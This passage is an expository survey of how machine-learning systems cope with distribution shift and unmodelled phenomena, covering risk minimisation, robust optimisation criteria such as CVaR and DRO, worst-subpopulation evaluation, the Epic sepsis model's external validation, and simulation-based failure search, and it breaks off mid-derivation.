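# Adapting machine-learning systems to unmodelled phenomena: from best-case to worst-case performance guarantees

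## What a guarantee of average performance assumes

Engineers train a machine-learning model on past cases, such as scans with a doctor's diagnosis or road scenes with the pedestrians marked, by adjusting it until its outputs match the recorded answers. They then use it on new cases. The usual evidence that it will do well is a low average error, but that evidence applies only while new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. This often stops being true, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a town gets its first snow in twenty years.

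Robustness research aims for stronger guarantees that hold under a stated amount of change. It also looks for ways to cope with unmodelled phenomena, which affect a system but are not represented in its data, variables or assumptions. Protection usually reduces accuracy in ordinary conditions, so the engineer has to decide how much of it to build in.

### Cases, loss and risk

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the standard formal model of learning, which has three parts. A generator draws inputs x independently from a probability distribution that is "fixed but unknown". A supervisor assigns an answer y to each input, also according to a fixed and unknown distribution. The learning machine can compute any of a set of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of its adjustable parameters. A case is a pair (x, y), and a loss function L measures how wrong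 the answer f(x, w) is when the right answer is y. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

The risk of a function is its expected loss over the whole distribution P of cases:

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

"Risk" here means the average loss under P, which nobody can compute because P is unknown. Vapnik's remedy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which replaces R with the average loss on the training cases and picks the w that minimises it. Least-squares fitting and maximum-likelihood estimation are both examples of ERM.

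### What the standard guarantee promises

Training picks the function that performs best on the training cases, so its average performance on those cases tends to overstate its performance on new ones. Generalisation theory bounds this overstatement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple version of the bound, for a system that chooses among a finite number M of classifiers after seeing N independent cases.

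Start with one classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error rate is an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average misses the true rate by more than ε: at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Training looks first and chooses afterwards, so the bound has to hold for all M classifiers at once, and adding up their M separate chances of a miss achieves that. Solving for ε, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier's training error lies within

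√( (ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

of its true error. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 cases and δ at 5 percent, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. With a million classifiers it grows only to 3.0, since M enters through its logarithm.

A neural network with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many functions. For such classes, Vapnik's bounds replace the count M with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Zhao warns that these bounds are often too loose to be informative for large modern networks, so practitioners rely on a held-out test set. Because the model is fixed before it is evaluated on that set, the one-classifier inequality applies, and 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the true error to within about 1.4 percentage points.

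As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses, the theory assumes that some true distribution P governs the data but assumes nothing about its shape. The bound is strong in that it holds for any P, but P must be the same in training and in use.

### What happens when the distribution changes

Zhao writes the risk under Q, the distribution in use, as the risk under P plus an extra term for the change of distribution. The standard guarantee limits the gap between the training sample and P, but not the extra term.

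In an invented example, cases come in three kinds, and two models have different error rates on each.

| | Common cases | Less common cases | Rare cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in training | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Model A errs on | 2% | 10% | 60% | 6.1% |
| Model B errs on | 6% | 8% | 20% | 7.0% |

Model A has the lower average error, so ERM will choose it given enough data. Its 60 percent failure rate on rare cases adds only 3 points to its average error, less than the 3.2 points it gains over model B on common cases. If the rare share rises to 20 percent and the common share falls to 65 percent, model A's average error rises from 6.1 to 14.8 percent, while model B's rises from 7.0 to 9.1 percent.

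B becomes better than A once rare cases exceed about 7 percent of the total. More data from the training mixture would not reveal this. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 108,000 cases are enough to establish with 95 percent confidence that A is better than B under that mixture. That conclusion would be correct, but A would no longer be better if rare cases rose from one in twenty to one in thirteen.

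This kind of change, called a subpopulation shift, alters the mixture of groups but not each model's error rate within each group, so anyone who has measured those rates can calculate the damage in advance. For other changes, this calculation isn't possible, and Zhao gives a short proof of why. Suppose some region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use. Two possible worlds could have the same right answers everywhere else but opposite answers inside that region. Both would produce identical training data, so any learning procedure would return the same model in both, and in at least one of them that model would be wrong on at least half the region.

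A popular milder assumption is covariate shift, under which the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that learning can still fail under this assumption unless the two sets of inputs also resemble each other and some available classifier does well on both distributions. The paper also shows that reweighting the training cases to match the new inputs, a common remedy, can help a great deal in one task and do serious harm in another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data.

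In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will do well on another. For yes-or-no classification, they showed that error in use is at most the sum of three terms: the error in training conditions, half a measure of how far apart the two sets of inputs are (as far as classifiers of the given type can tell), and the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions. The engineer can estimate the distance with only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Estimating the last term requires the right answers there, which the engineer lacks, so in practice its value has to be assumed.

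Even estimating a model's error on unlabelled data requires an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same training data and the same unlabelled new inputs can be consistent with two different error rates, depending on which kind of shift produced them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) calls learning "hopeless" when the training and test distributions have no relationship, and allows the algorithm to refuse to produce a model when it detects a shift.

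The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution persists mostly because it makes the mathematics tractable. According to the US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional machine learning assumes a single, stationary distribution, and its methods break down when that distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real use. Matching the training and test distributions isn't always ideal in theory either. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner can sometimes learn a class of functions from a different training distribution but not from one identical to the test distribution.

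### Best-case means "true if the model is right"

A guarantee of this kind is called best-case because it assumes that the model of the world is correct, not because it assumes favourable inputs. ERM assumes only one fixed distribution, but many systems assume much more.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution, and mis-specified if none does. For a well-specified model, subject to technical conditions, maximising predictive accuracy recovers the true parameters as data accumulate. For a mis-specified one, there may be no true parameters to recover. He illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 on that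 range. At x = 3, however, it predicts 2.8 when the true value is 9. More data from the same range would not change the best line, whereas training inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 would make it three times as steep.

This differs from overfitting, where a model fits noise because it has too little data. A more flexible model would have removed the error inside the observed range, and here a quadratic would also have been right outside it. But any curve that follows x² between 0 and 1 and then departs from it would fit the data equally well, so predictions outside that range still depend on an assumption.

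Steinhardt also describes how a missing variable distorts what a model learns. A model of drink purchases that lacks the outdoor temperature will attribute the demand for cold drinks to whichever recorded variable correlated with temperature, or will overestimate how erratic the customers are. It can still predict well until someone changes the conditions.

### Known unknowns and unmodelled phenomena

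The model in that example omits the outdoor temperature entirely, which is different from including it with an uncertain value. Thomas Dietterich built his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence around this difference. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), uses "known unknowns" for the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, for example with a probability distribution or an interval. "Unknown unknowns" are the aspects its models do not capture. In his account, AI research until the early 1980s dealt mainly with fully known worlds such as chess, where uncertainty came only from unfinished computation. From about 1980, researchers learned to assign probabilities to hidden variables, as in medical diagnosis. He thought a third period had just begun, in which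 the task was to act well amid unmodelled phenomena.

For example, his own laboratory trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 categories, and it did well on a separate test set. But real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system had to assign each of these to one of its insect categories. The test accuracy therefore held only for samples without such objects.

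Dietterich gives two different kinds of reason for not modelling everything. One is that it cannot be done, as AI researchers found early on when they tried to describe actions in logic. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. For a car to start, it must have fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action.

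The other reason is that a complete model would be a bad thing to try to learn. Dietterich offers a rough relation:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

A model of every aspect of the world would be enormously complex and would need an enormous amount of data. This relation between complexity and data matches a bound that Zhao proves for the case where some classifier in the class is perfect and training finds one that makes no training mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of that classifier is at most (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / N, where M is the number of classifiers in the class and N is the number of training examples. The relation is less reliable as a general law, because very large networks often predict better than their parameter counts would suggest. Zhao treats explaining this as one of the field's main questions. The qualification and ramification problems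 do not depend on the relation, and they are enough to support the conclusion that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model.

He doesn't take this as a reason to keep models small. He thinks the systems of 2017 failed mainly because they modelled almost nothing, and that adding knowledge would help, although each addition can also introduce an error that spreads through later inferences.

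The National Academies distinguish reliability (performing well under expected conditions), robustness (still performing well when conditions differ slightly from those expected) and resilience (performing or recovering under conditions nobody predicted). In 2025 they concluded that machine learning had concentrated on reliability, had recently begun to address robustness, and had largely neglected resilience.

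### Older roots

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. His distinction matches Dietterich's only loosely, because a businessman may be able to name something he cannot put odds on, but he cannot name an unknown unknown.

The rule of preparing for the worst comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, judged a procedure by its risk in the least favourable state of the world. How much John von Neumann's 1928 work influenced him is disputed, according to the University of St Andrews biography of Wald. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated this "minimax" rule alongside the Bayes solution, which minimises an average risk. When the same idea is stated for gains, it is called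 maximin and means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

The two rules pick different models. Someone who trusts the 80/15/5 mixture averages over it and picks A. Wald's rule is for someone who knows nothing about the mixture and must allow for the worst one, which is all rare cases. It picks B, because A errs on 60 percent of rare cases and B on 20 percent. The usual complaint against Wald's rule is that it would pick B even if rare cases turned up once in a million.

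Peter Huber's robust statistics, which began with a 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution, takes a position between assuming a single distribution and allowing any distribution at all. Huber supposed that most observations follow the assumed distribution but that a small fraction ε come from another, about which he assumed nothing. A larger ε allows a wider set of distributions. He then looked for the estimator with the best worst-case precision over that set. The ordinary average does badly here because a single extreme reading can shift it by any amount. Huber's estimator treats small deviations as the average does and limits the influence of large ones. Robust control, which designs controllers to stay stable under bounded errors in the model of a machine, takes a similar approach, as does distributionally robust optimisation, a much later method for training models.

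### Three kinds of promise

"Model A errs on 6.1 percent of cases" is a guarantee about average performance under one model of the world. This kind of guarantee is the easiest to obtain and often the most useful, but it is only as good as the mixture of cases it assumes.

A worst-case guarantee covers every member of a stated set. Suppose the set contains all mixtures in which rare cases make up at most 20 percent, less common cases make up 15 percent, and common cases make up the rest. The highest average error across these mixtures is 9.1 percent for model B and 14.8 percent for model A. This guarantee doesn't require knowing which mixture is likely, but it does require specifying the set, and a fourth kind of case, for which neither model has a measured error rate, lies outside it. Worst-case guarantees therefore protect against known unknowns, and cover an unmodelled phenomenon only where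 its effects happen to fall inside the set.

Some guarantees also assume no distribution at all. A system that is told the right answer after each case can run both models and give more weight to whichever has made fewer mistakes. For well-designed procedures of this kind, mathematicians have proved limits on regret, the amount by which the procedure does worse than the best fixed choice made in hindsight. These limits hold for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent. Over a long run, the procedure does nearly as well per case as the better of A and B. But this guarantee is only relative to the two models, so if both fail on the cases that arrive, the procedure can meet it and still be wrong most of the time.

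## Finding out how a system fails when its assumptions break

The comparison between models A and B relied on a table of each model's error rate on each kind of case. In a real project, an engineer has to produce that table by writing down the conditions under which the system should work, then measuring its performance at the edges of those conditions and outside them.

### Stating the operating conditions

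Safety engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. For a driverless truck, these might be motorways in dry weather at up to 90 kilometres an hour. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) uses a truck on a freeway to illustrate the next step, scenario analysis, in which engineers go through the situations that can arise in the domain. If a vehicle cuts in from the left, for example, the truck could have a front, rear or side collision or run off the road, causing death, severe injury or physical damage. For each scenario the engineers estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. They also settle how much risk society will accept, which in this example is one death in 100 million hours.

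Machine-learning teams usually start by gathering data from as many sources as they can, often data collected for another purpose, so nothing ensures that the training cases cover the domain. The National Academies recommend writing requirements for the data first. The team then collects an initial batch, studies how the cases vary, compares that variation with a list of everything that could vary in the domain, and collects the missing cases.

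They also describe a public data set that the field needs and mostly lacks. It would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. The learner would have to keep risk (here, harm multiplied by probability) below a set tolerance for every mixture of scenarios in a stated range. That would be a worst-case guarantee over that range.

A scenario list still contains only what its writers thought of. It can miss a shortcut, which is a correlation with no causal basis that a model has learned to rely on. If engineers can guess the correlation, they can collect data that breaks it. Otherwise, they can use methods that show which parts of an image led to an output, but the National Academies consider these too labour-intensive at scale.

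### The worst subpopulation of a given size

The groups on which a model does badly are often combinations of traits that nobody thought to list. For instance, the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin vary much more when patients are grouped by age and race together than by either alone. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method for measuring a model's performance on the worst group without naming the groups in advance.

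The engineer chooses some attributes Z, such as age, race or region, and a minimum size α. A subpopulation is then any part of the population, picked out by Z, that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. Write μ(z) for the model's average loss on cases whose attributes are z. The worst-case subpopulation loss is

W(α) = the largest average of μ(Z) over all subpopulations of size α or more

The worst subpopulation consists of the cases with the highest μ, so finding it doesn't require searching through the infinitely many subpopulations. W(α) is therefore the average of μ over the worst fraction α of cases, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk.

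For models A and B, with the kind of case as Z and α at 20 percent, the worst fifth consists of the rare cases (5 percent of all cases) and the less common ones (15 percent). Model A errs on 22.5 percent of that fifth and model B on 11 percent. The engineer can also set an acceptable loss and find how small a subpopulation can get before the model's loss on it could exceed that limit. If the limit is 15 percent, model B stays within it for every subpopulation above about 9 percent of the total, and model A for every subpopulation above about 32 percent.

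In real data μ is unknown. The engineer sees one loss for each case, and with many attributes hardly any two cases share the same z. Li and colleagues estimate W(α) in two stages, on separate parts of the data:

1. On the first part, they train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z.
2. On the second part, they use those predictions to find the worst fraction α of cases and average the predicted losses there. They then add a correction, the average amount by which the actual losses of those cases exceed the predicted ones.

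They then swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the results. The correction matters because the second model is only an estimate. If it predicts a 10 percent error rate in the selected group and the observed rate is 13 percent, the correction adds the missing 3 points. Under technical conditions, the final estimate converges at the usual rate for an average, even if the second model learns more slowly.

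Earlier work had found that simple linear regression predicts the right warfarin dose as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues applied the method to data from 4,788 patients and found that linear regression also matched the other models on the worst-performing subpopulations, down to 5 percent of patients. But all four models they tested did badly on these subpopulations, with losses up to six times the average.

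Li and colleagues' second test used satellite photographs, which a model must sort into 62 types of land use. Four neural networks had almost the same accuracy on images from the same years as the training data. One was built on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. A different network had the lowest average loss. It was trained with IRM, a penalty meant to make it use features that work the same way everywhere. The CLIP-based network was clearly the best on worst-case subpopulation loss. Li and colleagues then tested all four on images taken in 2016–2018.

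| Network | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM training | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The measure picked the best network for the later images without using any of them. But this is only one comparison among four networks, and the best one still lost 23 points on African images. The method only reweights cases already in the data, so it cannot represent a group missing from the data or a change in the right answers for a given kind of input.

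### Splitting a drop into its causes

Once some labelled cases from the new setting are available, an engineer can ask why performance fell. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They can compare that relation only for inputs that occur in both settings. They therefore construct a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in training and in use, the shared density is proportional to

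p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones. The shared inputs are those that it cannot tell apart. With equal numbers of cases from each setting, each training case gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is a new one, and each new case gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from training. This yields four average losses:

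1. the loss on the training distribution;
2. the loss on the shared inputs, with outcomes from the training setting;
3. the loss on the shared inputs, with outcomes from the new setting;
4. the loss on the new distribution.

The total drop is the difference between the first and last losses, and each step isolates one cause. From 1 to 2, the loss rises if the new setting has more of the inputs that were already hard in training. From 2 to 3, only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. From 3 to 4, the loss rises if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

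Cai and colleagues applied this to the satellite images and to models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Experiment | More of the hard familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: trained on West Virginia, used on Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Jobs: trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
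| Jobs: trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 70 percent in West Virginia to 61 percent in Maryland, mostly because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Cai and colleagues caused this change deliberately by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so the same recorded inputs went with different outcomes in the two states. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. Steinhardt's missing temperature variable harms performance in the same way.

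In the second experiment, the training data included nobody over 25, so new data was needed. Retraining on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. In the third, older people were present but scarce, and giving them more weight in training raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. Reweighting is the natural remedy for the first column, but it worked here even though the third column was larger. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input columns can be somewhat arbitrary. The division between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes is more dependable.

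The satellite results show why domain-adversarial training, a popular remedy, failed. This method makes a network learn internal features whose distribution looks the same in both settings. As intended, it reduced the performance drop due to input changes from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relation between those features and the right answer now differed between the settings, which caused a drop of 5.3 points, so the total drop stayed at about 7.

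The method needs labelled cases from the new setting, though far fewer than training would take. It handles only two distributions at a time, applies only to average losses, and breaks down if the two settings share no inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the relation between inputs and outputs is ill-defined when the inputs do not overlap. It offers a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples, and an error bound that combines the new measure with a measure of input change.

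### A drop in deployment: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, and the software includes a model that warns of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

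In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This means that the model had a 63 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen case of sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

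In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the 0.63.

The definition of sepsis explains at least part of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The figure could therefore be correct for the outcome Epic chose, but doctors needed to know about a different outcome. In the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, redefining the outcome would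 count as a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which reweighting patients would not repair.

A later study of nine hospitals, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illness in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. An operational design domain should include this kind of information, but hundreds of hospitals had installed the system before the study reported it.

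### Which shifts occur in real data

Developers want to know in advance which kind of change to expect. The satellite test of Li and colleagues used a data set from WILDS, a collection that researchers assembled to study naturally arising shifts, such as those between hospitals, regions or years. Similar collections have followed. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for tabular data, cites Wild-Time for change over time, TableShift and Wild-Tab for tables, and two editions of Shifts for large-scale tasks.

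Many tests still use shifts that researchers create themselves. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) includes 292 of them, each made by splitting a data set in two by a single feature, training on one part plus a tenth of the other, and testing on the rest. The cause of such a shift is known, but real changes rarely follow a single recorded feature. The paper therefore also uses census data from the 50 states and Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018, in which many things change at once with place and time.

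In engineering data, one kind of shift can easily be mistaken for another. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) assigns each of several data sets a physical variable along which conditions change, such as the age of concrete, the ambient temperature or the speed of a ship. If that variable is one of the model's inputs, and cases enter the training set with a probability that depends only on it, the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In two of the data sets, the shift follows something that is not an input. The air-quality data shift with the calendar date, so seasons and sensor drift can change what a given reading means. The aircraft-engine data shift with the type of fault. The benchmark analyses these two data sets separately, as conditional or deployment shifts.

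The kind of shift depends partly on which variables the model includes. A change in an included variable is an input shift, while a change in an omitted one can alter the relation between the inputs and the output. Because no model includes every variable that matters, protection against input shifts alone will often miss changes that occur in use.

### Searching for failures too rare to observe

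All these measurements require cases in which the system went wrong. At Dietterich's target for the truck, one death in 100 million hours, such cases would be almost impossible to obtain.

A system with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), of completing n independent trials without a failure. This falls below 5 percent when pn exceeds about 3, so n trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. To show a death rate below one in 100 million hours, the truck needs about 300 million hours without a death. A thousand trucks driving day and night would take 34 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours. The result would hold only for the software the trucks had run and the mix of conditions they had driven in.

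Engineers therefore look for failures in simulation, where they can choose the cases. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from recorded traffic scenes and makes one of the other vehicles drive more awkwardly. It changes that vehicle's acceleration and the curve of its path within physical limits, while keeping it clear of other road users and of the path the human driver took, so the human's route remains safe. The program then alters the recorded laser-sensor data to match, runs the whole driving system on the altered data, and scores the planned route for collisions and for deviation from the human's route. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next change, and the program keeps the worst scene it finds.

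Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems on 409 scenes, in both original and altered form. Altering the scenes raised the share with a collision within five seconds from 8.5 to 32.0 percent for P3, the best system on the original scenes, and from 14.5 to 42.2 percent for the system that did worst on the altered ones. Retraining P3 with altered scenes added to its training data cut its collision rate to 17.7 percent on altered scenes and 7.3 percent on the original ones.

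These percentages are not collision rates on the road, because Wang and colleagues picked the stretch of each recording with the most potential for conflict, and the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the tested car. The scenes are also specific to the system under test, so a library of old failures is a weak test of a new system. Scenes found by attacking the simplest system made P3 collide only 6.8 percent of the time, less often than the original scenes did.

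To turn simulated failures into a failure rate, engineers have to correct for the bias that the search introduces. They need a model of normal operation that gives the probability p(x) of each situation x in real use. If the search picks x with probability q(x), they weight a failure in x by p(x)/q(x). A failing situation that is ten times as likely in the search as in real use therefore counts as one tenth of a failure.

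Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a variant of this idea on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They described each approach by two numbers, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and had a flight simulator draw the view. A failure meant that the network missed the runway. After each round they fitted a cheap statistical model that predicts, for any angle and distance, whether the network will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. This model chose three new situations for the next round:

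- one where it was most uncertain;
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one drawn from inside the predicted failure region.

All three choices favoured situations that were likely in real use, though for the first two this preference faded during the search. After 333 rounds, the network had failed in 571 of 999 simulated views (57.2 percent). Moss and colleagues then used the surrogate model to predict success or failure over a fine grid of angles and distances and weighted each point by its probability in operation, which gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58 percent. Random sampling from normal operation would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 views, too few to show where the failure regions lie. On three test problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the true rate.

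The estimate for the runway network has no such check, and it depends heavily on p(x). Moss and colleagues assumed that the angle of descent follows a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, a network that fails only above 5 degrees would fail in about 3 approaches out of 100,000. If the true standard deviation were 0.6, it would fail about 14 times as often. The rarer the failure, the more the estimate depends on the tail of the assumed distribution, where there is the least data.

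The two numbers do not include weather, time of day or different runways, so the 0.58 percent does not account for them. Moss and colleagues suggest learning p(x) from recorded flights and flying a sample of the safe situations to check the simulator against reality. Their method supplements traditional software assurance in certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft.

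## Choosing a criterion between the average and the worst case

Choosing between models A and B requires a criterion, a rule that turns a model's losses into a single number for ranking. ERM uses the average loss, and Wald's minimax rule uses the worst-case loss. Other criteria have a setting that can be adjusted between these two extremes.

These criteria differ in the kind of change they allow for. A model chosen to withstand a shift in the proportions of groups in the data may have no protection against blurred camera images, and making the same criterion more conservative won't add any.

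### The trouble with preparing for the worst

Minimax works like a game in which the engineer chooses a model and an imaginary adversary then chooses the conditions that maximize the model's loss. Dietterich objects that this often leads to very poor solutions, because the adversary can create an extremely bad worst case.

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of a firm choosing a site for a hub. Its customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub. If the forecast of where customers live is right, the best site is their average location. If an adversary can put the customers anywhere in the region, the best site is its centre, whatever the forecast. The guarantee on average frustration is then the square of the region's radius, which is too weak to be useful if the region is large.

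The usual compromise is to give the adversary a budget. In Dietterich's version, each uncertain quantity may deviate from its expected value, but the total deviation cannot exceed B. Solving the problem for several values of B shows how much ordinary performance falls as protection increases.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies this idea to whole distributions. The adversary may choose any distribution Q in an ambiguity set, usually everything within a radius r of the training distribution P. The engineer then chooses the model that minimises

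max E_Q[loss], over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r

where D measures the distance between distributions. A radius of zero gives ERM. The choice of D determines what the budget can buy, and so what the model can withstand.

### Extra weight on the worst group

The simplest dial needs only the table of error rates. Give the worst group a weight w between 0 and 1 and score each model by

(1 − w) · average loss + w · loss on the worst group

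If w is the weight on the worst group, model A scores 0.061 + 0.539w and model B scores 0.070 + 0.13w, where lower is better. The two scores are equal at w = 0.022, so a 3 percent weight on the worst group is enough to choose B.

With weight w, the score is the worst average loss that can result if the adversary replaces a fraction w of the cases with cases from any of the known groups. This is Huber's contamination model applied to groups. At w = 0.022, the adversary can raise the share of rare cases to about 7 percent, where B overtakes A.

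This criterion requires someone to name the groups first. It also misses any change within a group, such as the rare cases becoming harder.

### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, doesn't need named groups. Setting α = 1 gives the plain average, and shrinking α towards 0 gives the worst case.

CVaR is also a form of DRO, in which the adversary can multiply the probability of each case by any weight between 0 and 1/α, as long as the weights average 1. To maximise the expected loss, it gives the worst fraction α of cases weight 1/α and all others 0, so the expected loss becomes the average over that fraction. At α = 0.2, for instance, no kind of case can become more than five times as common as in training.

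A second formula avoids the search over weights. For any permitted weights W and any number η,

E[W · loss] = η + E[W · (loss − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) · E[max(loss − η, 0)]

The equality holds because the weights average 1, and the inequality holds because W lies between 0 and 1/α. The two sides are equal when η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest and W puts all its weight on losses above η. CVaR is therefore the smallest value of the right-hand side over all η. Minimising over η and the model's parameters together turns the minimax problem into an ordinary minimisation.

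To apply this to models A and B, we assign every case its group's error rate as its loss. For α of at least 0.2, the CVaR of model A is then 0.02 + 0.041/α and that of model B is 0.06 + 0.010/α. The two are equal at α = 0.775, and B is better at smaller α. At α = 0.775, the adversary can multiply any group's share by at most 1.29.

The result would differ if each case had its own loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The worst cases would then be the mistakes, and CVaR would be the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. Model A makes fewer mistakes overall, so it would not rank below B at any α. Reweighting helps a neglected group only if the losses show which cases are hard. Error rates by group do this, as does a loss that depends on the model's confidence, provided the model is less confident on hard cases.

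CVaR belongs to a larger family of criteria based on f-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies a family with a parameter k greater than 1. Each criterion counts only losses above a threshold η, raises the excess to the power k/(k − 1) and averages the result. As k grows, the criterion approaches CVaR, and k = 2 corresponds to the chi-squared divergence. Smaller values of k permit more extreme shifts at the same radius.

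Under the chi-squared criterion, the choice switches from model A to model B at a radius of 0.0044. This radius is hard to interpret on its own, but for model A it allows the share of rare cases to rise from 5 to 7 percent.

Protection against larger shifts also requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for k below 2, the trained model approaches the best achievable worst-case loss more slowly than the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. At k = 1.5, halving the gap takes about eight times as much data instead of four. In their experiments, the robust models did better on hard subpopulations and somewhat worse on average. Duchi and Namkoong also note that the method is not guaranteed to beat ERM under shifts other than the worst one.

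### Charging the adversary for each departure

A penalty can replace the hard limit on the adversary. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(q/p)]

where q and p are the probabilities that the two distributions give to a case. It is zero when they agree. With a setting t > 0, the penalised worst case is the maximum over Q of

E_Q[loss] − (1/t) · D(Q‖P)

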